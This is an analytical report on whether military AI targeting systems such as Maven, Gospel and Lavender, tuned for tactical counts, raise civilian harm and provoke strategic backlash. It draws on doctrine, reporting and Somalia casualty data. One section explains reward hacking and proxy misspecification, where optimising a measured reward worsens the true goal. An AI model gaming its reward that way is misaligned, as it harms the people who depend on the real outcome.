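# Whether narrowly optimised military AI undermines strategic goals through backlash against civilian harm

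## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them find and choose targets. The software searches surveillance video, intercepted messages and other intelligence for people, vehicles and buildings that may belong to an enemy, and it works much faster than human analysts. Governments often report the outcome as a count of targets struck, but even a high count doesn't show whether they are winning the war. In April 2026 the White House announced that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war on Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

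Some critics of military AI argue that a system can score well on such counts and, by doing so, make the war harder to win, because strikes that cause civilian harm (death, injury or loss of property among civilians) provoke a backlash. Backlash here means any response that makes the responsible side's aims harder to achieve, such as witnesses no longer talking to its soldiers, relatives of the dead joining the enemy, or voters at home losing patience. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) make a version of this argument in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*. They write that armed forces that build their targeting around data pursue efficiency and mistake it for efficacy, the ability to achieve what the war is for. But they leave open whether this style of targeting brings strategic victory.

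The claim is easier to test as a chain of four links:

1. The people who build and run a targeting system optimise it for a tactical metric. That is, they adjust it so that some number, such as targets found per day, improves.
2. This changes how much civilian harm occurs, and the change is for the worse.
3. People respond to the harm in ways that hurt the side that caused it.
4. The response costs that side more than it gained from the extra tactical success.

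All four links have to hold, and each is a question of fact. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be only 24 per cent. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the United Nations in 2025 that AI tools may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm if people design and use them properly. Where that happens, the second link fails. The monitoring group Airwars, writing about the Iran campaign, cautioned that the rate of civilian harm cannot be predicted from the number of targets hit alone, though early signs there pointed to a high rate. Later links could fail if people resent the harm but can do little about it, or if their response is small.

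The last three links can be written as an inequality that compares a war fought with the system to the same war fought without it. If *G* is the extra tactical gain, *H* the extra civilian harm, and *b* the strategic loss from the backlash that each unit of harm provokes, the claim is that *bH* > *G*, with *H* and *b* both above zero. There is no agreed unit for *b* or *G*, and *b* is unlikely to be constant, since a first strike on a quiet village may lose more goodwill than a tenth strike on a town already at war. The inequality is still useful for rejecting some bad arguments. Evidence that civilians hate air strikes is relevant only to *b*, and evidence that an AI system makes mistakes does not settle *H* unless we also know how many mistakes people made without it.

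### Metrics, goals and proxies

A tactical metric measures immediate military output, such as targets found, strikes carried out, fighters killed, or minutes from detection to strike. A strategic goal is the political or military result for which a side fights the war, such as a stable government or an end to attacks. US doctrine distinguishes measures of performance, which track whether units carried out their tasks, from measures of effectiveness, which track whether the situation is moving towards the objective. In a 2020 paper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff summarised the first kind as the question "are we doing things right". The latest US manual on the subject, the ALSSA Center's *Operation Assessment* (2026), added an appendix on both kinds. A staff officer can count strikes the same evening, but evidence that a province has become more stable may take months to arrive, and the improvement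 could have several causes.

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of the goal it is meant to stand for. Machine-learning researchers have studied proxies closely because they train most systems on one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, sets out the standard account, in which nobody observes the true objective directly and the system learns to maximise a proxy reward. The proxy is misspecified when it ranks outcomes in a different order from the true objective, so that some worse outcome earns a higher score. In many cases the two agree early in training and diverge as optimisation continues. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking is the damaging case, in which further gains on the proxy make the true result worse.

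Pan and colleagues (2022) divided the ways a proxy can go wrong into three types, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. All three could plausibly occur in military systems. An objective that includes civilian harm but gives it too little weight is misweighted. One that treats the number of fighters killed as equivalent to a weaker enemy has an ontological error, because it measures the wrong concept. One that counts effects only through the day of the strike has a scope error, because it misses the reaction over the following month.

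A formal result also bears on the first two links. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) recounts Wang and Huang's proof that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must under-invest in the qualities those measurements leave out. This suggests that a targeting system scored only on targets found will put too little effort into sparing civilians. Civilian harm would not necessarily rise, because a system that identifies fighters more accurately might spare civilians as a by-product, even if it spares fewer than a better-specified system would.

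The systems are mostly AI decision-support systems, software that detects, ranks or recommends targets for people who approve the strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides the functions of these systems into describing (flagging relevant information), predicting (such as forecasting enemy movements) and recommending action. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks a target without further human input once someone has switched it on. Decision-support systems are also used earlier, when staff draw up target lists, and they cause harm indirectly. If the software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the farmer is harmed only if a person acts on the mistake. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this person can drift into approving whatever the system recommends. The first link of the chain therefore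 concerns an organisation as much as a program. An army that rewards its officers for the number of targets they approve could pursue a metric just as narrowly with quite modest software.

### A strike that succeeds and fails

The claim is strongest in counterinsurgency, a campaign by a government or its allies against an armed group that lives among the population. The two kinds of assessment can give opposite results there, as in this invented example. A decision-support system flags a house where four insurgents are making roadside bombs. An officer checks the images and approves a strike, which destroys the house eleven minutes after detection. It kills all four insurgents and five members of the family next door. The strike log records a valid target, four fighters killed and a fast time. But two people on that street who had been phoning the army whenever they saw someone burying a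 bomb now stop, and six cousins of the dead family join the insurgents. Over the next two months the group plants more bombs than before, and the road that the government wanted to reopen stays closed.

The US military has used much the same reasoning for two decades. Its counterinsurgency manual, *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* (2006), calls an operation that kills five insurgents counterproductive if the collateral damage leads fifty more to join. The numbers are illustrative, and the manual does not estimate how often this happens. A list of maxims from the same manual, the U.S. Army/Marine Corps' *Paradoxes of Counterinsurgency Operations*, includes "Tactical success guarantees nothing" and a warning that more force is sometimes less effective, with an exception for when the enemy is "coming over the barricades". Such doctrine is evidence of what experienced officers believed after several hard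 years in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it cannot establish how large the effect is.

### Why information from civilians matters

In the example, the two phone calls that stopped may have mattered more than the six recruits. *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012), a study of the Iraq war, opens with a line from the British general Frank Kitson: "the problem of defeating the enemy consists very largely of finding him". US-led forces in Iraq had far more firepower than they needed to destroy any insurgent group they could locate, but they lacked the information to locate them. In *The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties*, Shaver and Shapiro (2017) describe how the insurgents' greater knowledge of who and where they are roughly offsets the state's greater power.

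Insurgents hide among civilians, who do not point them out, whether from sympathy or fear. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas calls this the identification problem. His book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the enemy. It also reports that Britain's domestic intelligence service revealed in 1993 that it was spending 44 per cent of its budget on the Irish Republican Army, which had about six hundred fighters. But insurgents are very vulnerable once somebody identifies them. The French resistance lost more people between 1942 and 1944 to betrayal from within than to German action.

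Civilians with information therefore have real leverage, even if only a few of them use it. Condra and Shapiro report that US-led forces in Iraq generally launched a raid on information from two independent sources, and that one successful raid could weaken the insurgents in an area for weeks or months. One or two people keeping quiet could therefore change the level of violence. The third link of the chain depends on what civilians do, and they can keep quiet without having changed their politics. Kalyvas separates support as an attitude from support as behaviour, and warns against inferring one from the other. A Vietnamese farmer might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning, and each side would report him as a supporter.

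How civilians behave depends partly on the kind of violence they see. Kalyvas calls violence selective when the side using it tries to establish individual guilt and targets people for what they did. Indiscriminate violence targets people because they belong to a group, such as a family, a village or an ethnic group. Selective violence can still kill many people; by one estimate, the Vietcong selectively assassinated as many as 50,000. But when violence is selective, people who don't help the enemy can expect to be left alone. When it is indiscriminate, staying out of the conflict doesn't protect them, and joining the other side may give them some protection. In German-occupied Poland, members of the resistance often had better forged papers, prepared answers for the police and an organisation that would bribe officials to free them. People who had done nothing had none of this, and many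 died in random round-ups.

From this Kalyvas conjectures that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil war. When he wrote, researchers had no controlled comparisons of similar places with and without such violence, and a few detailed studies suggested that it sometimes worked. He also argues that violence people believe to be indiscriminate will have the effects of indiscriminate violence, whatever the attacker intended. This matters for AI-assisted strikes because the target's neighbours, who see a ruined house and dead children, have to guess at the reason without seeing the officer's file of evidence about him.

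Civilians who die beside an intended target fit neither category neatly. Condra and Shapiro treat such collateral damage as a subject of its own, and they found that insurgent attacks in Iraq rose in the weeks after coalition forces killed civilians. They acknowledge that a short-term rise in attacks might still precede a good long-term result, such as a negotiated settlement. Weekly attacks are also only a proxy for the strategic goal, though a much closer one than the number of targets struck.

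Two points in this literature count against the claim. First, Kalyvas argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that armed groups turn to indiscriminate violence because it requires far fewer resources than selective violence, which depends on information. If AI makes it easier to identify individual fighters correctly, it should make indiscriminate violence less tempting. Second, reviewing later studies in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2012) concedes that his original model relied too heavily on local informers as the source of that information. Paramilitaries in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja got most of their intelligence from guerrilla defectors, and Israel could gather enough to strike selectively in areas controlled by its much weaker Palestinian opponents. An army with enough sensors and software may depend less on tips from local civilians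 and so lose less when they stop providing them, though relatives of the dead could still take up arms.

### Lawful, moral and effective

Arguments about civilian harm often conflate whether a strike is lawful, whether it is moral, and whether it helps win the war.

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI names three principles of international humanitarian law that apply whatever technology an army uses. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to spare civilians. The people who use the software are responsible for complying with these rules. The rules permit some civilian deaths and, as Condra and Shapiro note, leave commanders a good deal of latitude.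 The strike on the bomb-makers' house may well have been lawful, but the neighbours' decision to stop phoning did not depend on whether it was.

Someone can also accept that a strike was lawful and still think it wrong, because the law sets only a minimum standard. Researchers have begun to separate legality from harm when they test AI. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for language models that make military decisions, tests whether models follow the legal rules of targeting and, as a separate question, how much civilian harm they tolerate.

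The claim about backlash concerns strategy, and the strategic answer can differ from the legal and moral ones. Condra and Shapiro observe that restraint, which many people regard as a moral duty of liberal democracies, was also strategically advantageous in Iraq. This is a finding about one war, and it could have come out the other way. Where harming civilians causes no backlash, the strategic case for restraint disappears, but the legal and moral cases remain.

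## What AI targeting systems are built and rewarded to do

The first link in the chain is that the people who build and run targeting systems optimise them for a tactical metric. No public evidence shows that any system in use has been trained to kill as many people as possible, though people often put it that way in public debate. A targeting system is usually a bundle of programs, most of which do something modest, such as spotting trucks in a video or sorting a list. Pressure for more strikes can come from elsewhere in the organisation, and following a target through the whole process shows where.

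### From sensor to strike

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy paper on AI and the laws of war, Dorsey (2025) describes the targeting cycle of Western armed forces in six phases. Commanders set objectives, staff develop and prioritise targets, they work out which weapons suit each one, they assign forces, the forces carry out the strike, and staff assess the result. The strategic goal guides the first phase and, in principle, the last. Dorsey finds that armed forces use AI mostly in the phases between, to develop targets, analyse weapon options and carry out missions.

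Suppose a truck with a rocket launcher is parked beside a workshop in a town. A drone films the street, a satellite photographs it and an antenna picks up a phone call nearby. The software puts these feeds on one map, and it is judged by how many sources it combines and how quickly. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

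Detection comes next. A computer-vision model takes in the video and puts out a box around the truck, with a label and usually a probability. Developers train such models on images that people have already labelled. A single algorithm might need 10,000 of them, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven. Training minimises a loss function, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The loss functions of military models are mostly secret, but a common choice for a yes-or-no label is

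*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 if the image shows a truck and 0 if it doesn't, and *p* is the probability that the model gives for a truck. If the truck is there and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the model gives it 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Success therefore means agreeing with the human labels. Nothing in the formula refers to strikes, deaths or the course of the war. Unless the developers add weights, it also penalises missing a real truck exactly as much as seeing one that isn't there.

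A model can do well on its training images and badly in the field. Maven's algorithms performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80 per cent one week into the first combat trials. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The two figures may measure different things, since a model can recognise most of the trucks in a video and still raise so many false alarms that most of its detections are wrong.

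Staff combine the detection of a truck with other intelligence, such as the phone call, and decide whether to nominate the truck as a target. They discard anything they could not lawfully strike and rank the rest. Software can suggest nominations and their order, and it helps match each target with a weapon. In the US system that CSIS describes, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The same screen can show where civilians live. This step produces an ordered list, and a good list has many valid targets with the important ones near the top.

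Staff then estimate civilian casualties from the weapon's blast radius, the type of building and the number of people likely to be inside. They may compare the estimate with a civilian casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike cannot go ahead or needs more senior approval. Dorsey, who uses the military term "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", worries that such numbers displace the legal judgement about whether the harm is excessive. Thresholds are also a crude measure of harm. Under a threshold of 15, a strike expected to kill 14 civilians passes just as one expected to kill one does, and a hundred strikes expected to kill 14 each could all pass and together kill 1,400 people.

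The estimates should be judged by whether they match the deaths that follow, but the inputs are sometimes poor. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) found data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. The data divided the Gaza Strip into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, though it resembled journalists' descriptions of a tool for monitoring evacuations.

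At the approval step, a person reads the file on the truck and answers yes or no. The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), describe this step as involving an analyst who identifies the target, an intelligence officer who approves the identification, and a commander who decides whether to strike. A refusal can be a good decision, but counting decisions is much easier than judging their quality.

After approval, the forces fire. At this stage, the strike counts as a success if it destroys the truck soon after detection. Analysts then assess the damage by comparing images from before and after the strike. The images show that the truck is gone, but they may not show who was in the workshop, and they cannot show what the victims' relatives did a month later. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that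 militaries cannot know whether their tools are making things better or worse if they don't assess the effects of operations involving AI.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project. The system brings nearly all the steps above into a single program, so a user can select a detected target, choose a weapon, order the strike and watch the result. According to CSIS, the version that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used in 2024 drew on 179 data sources. Users can also ask a large language model about the data in ordinary English.

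The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven's targeting functions in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed the people involved and watched one of the exercises. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. In 2022 the corps began using Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine, and Kraus reports that it passed on 267 on its busiest day.

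On 9 March 2026, ten days into the war on Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. That status gives a programme its own line in the defence budget. *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (DefenseScoop, 2026) cites an analyst who said it is about as permanent a position as a programme can have. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network.) A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven could now move from proposing targets for human review towards directing strikes, which would be "a big deal".

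The war also brought Maven more users. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces sustain the pace of the war's first 38 days, about 340 targets a day. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that relies on press reports, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes and that Anthropic's language model Claude helped suggest coordinates and rank targets.

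These figures show that US forces used Maven very widely, but not what it did in any particular strike. "Helping" could mean that a model found a launcher nobody had noticed, or that an officer used the map to choose an aircraft for a target that analysts had known about for years. The Pentagon has not published a breakdown.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's two best-known AI targeting systems are Gospel and Lavender. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical objects for an analyst to examine. Lavender combines data on people in Gaza and, by most accounts from outside the Israeli military, scores how likely each person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

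Both systems were built to address a shortage of targets. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, Israel created a targeting directorate with hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build up a "bank" of targets before a war, so that its forces would not run out once the fighting began. Media reports cited by Human Rights Watch divide Gospel's output into military targets (including tunnels), the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that, according to current and former intelligence analysts, the military struck to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. If those analysts are right, some planners expected harm to civilians to turn them against the insurgents, which is the opposite of backlash.

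Human Rights Watch inferred how Lavender probably works from a 2023 presentation by an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool that uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with a group of people the military believes are militants and a much larger group it has not classified. The algorithm learns which traits are common in the first group and searches for them in the second. According to the Jerusalem Post, which drew on Washington Post reporting, a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changed address or phone number, or were named in Hamas files.

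The training data for this method contain no confirmed civilians, so developers have to assume what share of the undecided group are militants before they can turn the scores into probabilities. A wrong assumption distorts the results for everyone. Some of the traits are also poor evidence in wartime, because a family that has fled its home twice will have changed address and perhaps phones.

According to reports cited by Human Rights Watch, officers then choose the score above which a person can become a target. This threshold could change while the algorithm stays the same. The European Institute of the Mediterranean, or IEMed (2025), notes that a high threshold would reduce deaths from mistaken identity if the system is good, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

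The figures most often quoted about Lavender come from an April 2024 investigation by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) summarised the investigation but said it could not verify the officers' account. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. One officer, in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. The reported threshold allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. *Will Israel's Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (2025), published by War on the Rocks, cites that figure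 as an example of permissive rules that AI can magnify.

In an account last updated in October 2026, the IDF call it "completely false" that Lavender and Gospel select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to strike unlawfully. They describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and say that an entry in it cannot be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. They also say that analysts must examine each of Gospel's suggestions independently, and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike and may not approve strikes by category. The account contains no error rate, review time or casualty threshold to compare with the reported ones. In a separate statement to the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the IDF said that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

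The two accounts conflict less than they seem. The IDF mostly describe what their rules require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. A rule that an analyst must check every suggestion does not determine how long the check takes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the two versions, suggests that the tools could have been a useful starting point if Israel had employed enough analysts to investigate every name and location properly.

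Even the 10 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If it means that a tenth of the people on the list did not belong there, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 of them. If it means that the system misjudges a tenth of everyone it scores, the share of people wrongly listed could be much higher. In an invented population of 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are fighters, a system that is right about 90 per cent of each group would flag 27,000 fighters and 47,000 civilians. The press accounts fit the first meaning better, since they describe a check on a sample of the list. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as an error, because the officers said that some people on the list had only a loose connection to a militant group.

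### Where narrow optimisation can enter

A targeting system's objective can leave out the strategic goal when developers choose the loss function, when users set thresholds, or when the organisation decides how much output it wants. The evidence for each of these is very different.

The little public information about these systems' loss functions suggests that they are trained to predict. Maven's first models learned to recognise people, vehicles and buildings, and according to Human Rights Watch, Lavender learned to recognise people who resemble known militants. These objectives are narrow, and a model can meet them perfectly while the war goes badly. But training a detector this way doesn't reward it for strikes on what it detects, and an officer could equally use it to keep bombs away from a crowded street.

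The evidence about thresholds is more direct, but most of it comes from anonymous sources. If the six officers were right, the Israeli military accepted a 10 per cent error rate and 15 or more civilian deaths for a low-ranking target. Neither number is part of an algorithm, so an officer could have changed both quickly without retraining anything. The War on the Rocks article similarly concludes that permissive rules of engagement, rather than AI itself, caused much of the harm in Gaza.

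Organisations' goals for these systems are the best documented part of the subject, because officials describe them openly and with some pride. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged its team by "the efficiency of targeting" instead of by software milestones. This was a sensible way to manage engineers, since it tied their work to something soldiers needed. Targeting efficiency was a closer proxy for winning a war than software milestones were, but still a distant one. Army leaders later set a goal of making 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. They count decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike it, so the goal is not a quota of strikes.

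Two outside experts who spoke to O'Connor think armed forces generally use the systems this way. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, said militaries deploy them mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

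The first link, that military AI is narrowly optimised, therefore holds mainly for organisations. No published document shows a model whose training rewards strikes or deaths. There is good evidence that the US Army judged the development of its main targeting system by a tactical metric, and reasonable evidence that Israel built its targeting directorate to keep up the supply of targets. If the narrowness lies in the organisations, engineers cannot remove it by retraining the model. A commander who wants more targets can get them from a well-designed system by lowering a threshold or giving reviewers less time.

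### When review becomes the bottleneck

Before these systems existed, finding something to strike was often the slowest part of targeting. In a book published in 2021, the commander of Unit 8200 complained of a "human bottleneck" in both locating new targets and approving them, according to the +972 text that Progressive Hub republished. Software has sped up locating targets far more than approving them, because an army can process ten times as much video without gaining any more experienced officers. This creates a backlog of targets awaiting approval.

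If a cell of 2,000 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour, it could spend two hours of staff time on each. A cell of 20 making as many decisions could spend 72 seconds on each, even if everyone in it did nothing else. Working 40 hours a week, one officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 names on the reported Lavender list in about five weeks. At one hour per name, the review would take almost 18 years.

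Less time for review can cancel out the benefit of a better model. In an invented example, analysts nominate 50 targets a day by hand, and 10 of them are mistakes. Reviewers with plenty of time catch eight, so two wrong targets are approved. A new system then nominates 240 targets a day with half the error rate, so 24 are mistakes. Hurried reviewers catch only half of these and approve 12 wrong targets a day. Wrong targets rise from 4.8 to 5.3 per cent of the approved list, even though the model is more accurate than the analysts. If the reviewers had still caught four in five mistakes, that share would have fallen by about half.

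The outcome therefore depends on how critically people treat a machine's recommendation when they are short of time. Psychologists call the tendency to over-trust such recommendations automation bias. Human Rights Watch cites research, some of it on military applications, in which people examined automated outputs less carefully and kept relying on them even when other information contradicted them. In September 2026, witnesses warned the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

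There is little direct evidence of over-reliance from targeting cells. One officer told Manson about agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The Israeli officer with 20 seconds per target described something similar. Both anecdotes suggest over-reliance, but neither proves it, because an officer who quickly accepts 50 correct detections of tanks in an open field has done nothing wrong. The useful statistic is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject. An army could measure it by adding known mistakes to the queue during an exercise and counting how many get through, as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons. Neither the Pentagon nor the IDF appears to have published such a figure.

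If analysts really did spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data, software that gathers it could free most of their working day for checking. CSIS takes this view of Maven and argues that it can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. The technology allows this, but an organisation that measures itself by targets per day always has a reason to spend the saved hours on more targets. US forces struck so fast in Iran that by July the head of Central Command was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to a news report that O'Connor cites.

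## Whether AI-assisted targeting harms more civilians or fewer

People who defend AI-assisted targeting usually have a single strike in mind, and they expect it to become more accurate. Critics usually count the dead at the end of a campaign. Both can be right at once, because total civilian harm is the product of two numbers:

*H* = *N* × *h*

Total civilian harm (*H*) is the number of strikes (*N*) multiplied by the average harm per strike (*h*). In a hypothetical example, an army's 100 strikes kill 50 civilians, or 0.5 per strike. A new system cuts that rate to 0.3 but also lets the army carry out 300 strikes. Each strike kills 40 per cent fewer civilians on average, but total deaths rise from 50 to 90.

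The equation gives a break-even point, but it is true by definition, so it can't be used to determine whether AI raises or lowers total harm. If the number of strikes grows *k* times, the total falls only if harm per strike falls by more than 1 − 1/*k*. An army that doubles its strikes therefore has to more than halve the harm per strike. CSIS attributes a tenfold increase in strikes to Maven on the first day of the war on Iran, and offsetting an increase of that size requires a cut of more than 90 per cent.

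That comparison is biased against the software because it covers only one day, while total harm depends on *N*, the number of strikes over the whole war. An army that works through a fixed list of 5,000 targets in a week instead of two months has not raised *N*. AI raises it by finding targets the army would otherwise have missed, or by making commanders willing to strike targets they would have left alone. Those strikes may harm more civilians than the average strike, because an army that hits its clearest targets first has weaker evidence for the ones further down the list. The extra strikes also bring tactical gains, so a rise in total harm would confirm the second link of the chain without settling the fourth.

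### Somalia before and after Maven

The most useful figures come from Somalia, where US forces have fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab for well over a decade. Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts below come from a summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

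| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4-fold |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2-fold |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3-fold |
| Share of strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4-fold |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from striking more often and about 19 from the higher rate. To keep the total at 25, US forces would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58 per cent from the old rate.

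The last row helps to explain the higher rate. About nine strikes harmed civilians in the first period and at least 31 in the second, and in both periods these strikes killed between two and three people each on average. Harmful strikes had become more common but no deadlier, which fits a change in how US forces chose or approved targets better than a change to heavier weapons. The increase could also be due to chance. With so few strikes, a gap between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

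None of this shows that AI caused the extra deaths, and Shabibi doesn't claim it did. The rules for strikes changed in the same year. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

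The timing also complicates the comparison, because the looser rules took effect nine months before Maven arrived and those months fall in the "before" period. If commanders responded to the new rules at once, the 64 strikes already reflect part of the effect. Monthly counts would help show whether a jump came in the spring of 2017, which would point to the rules, or in 2018, which would leave Maven as a possible cause.

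US forces in Somalia also barely used Maven at first. The early models picked up everything in view, and because they judged each frame of video separately, the boxes around objects flickered on and off. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the analysts "very quickly stopped using it". According to Kraus, the operators disconnected the software. They started using it again after the Maven team sent someone to work beside them and tune it, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. The software was therefore off for part of the "after" period and cannot have caused what happened during that time.

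We also don't know which of the 153 strikes involved AI. The number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*, Airwars version). The death counts are minimums based largely on local reports, and official counts are much lower. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths over the whole campaign, of which the US military has confirmed five.

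Shabibi is right to draw the narrower conclusion that the Somalia figures contain no evidence for the claim, common among Maven's advocates, that AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The figures don't rule it out either, since deaths might have risen even faster without the software.

### The van at Barisha

A strike in Syria shows how AI can contribute to civilian deaths without making a mistake. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound in the village of Barisha where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. They had most of their surveillance on the compound. According to Manson's book, as Shabibi recounts it, Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

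It was a van with three men inside. The only survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and had no idea a raid was under way. The attack killed his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blew off his right hand.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the minute before the attack from a redacted Pentagon report that NPR sued to obtain. The van turned onto the road towards the compound, with US ground troops about 344 metres ahead. US forces watched it drive 165 metres and did nothing to ward it off. An aircraft then fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of it. On an unlit road at night, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react, even at 15 miles an hour. US forces hit the van and then fired again at the men as they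 fled.

The Pentagon maintains that the three were enemy combatants who showed hostile intent by ignoring the warning. Its evidence is weak, because although a pilot reported secondary explosions, which would suggest weapons on board, the Pentagon's reviewers could not establish what had exploded. Officials also dropped an early claim that someone in the van had fired at the helicopters. The reviewers never contacted Barakat, and they counted the lack of metadata in photographs of the wreck against the claim of civilian harm, according to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results.

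If Manson's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test of its accuracy. People then decided, within about a minute, that the men inside were a threat. Larry Lewis, the former US adviser on civilian harm, told NPR that he would call this misidentification, in which troops mistake a civilian for someone hostile.

It is hard to say what would have happened without the software. The van might have passed unnoticed, or the troops up the road might have seen it later, at closer range, and fired without warning. Early detection also gave US forces some time they could have used to warn the driver sooner. In other operations too, if software makes an army much better at noticing people but no better at working out who they are, its soldiers will have to make quick decisions about more strangers.

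### How AI could protect civilians

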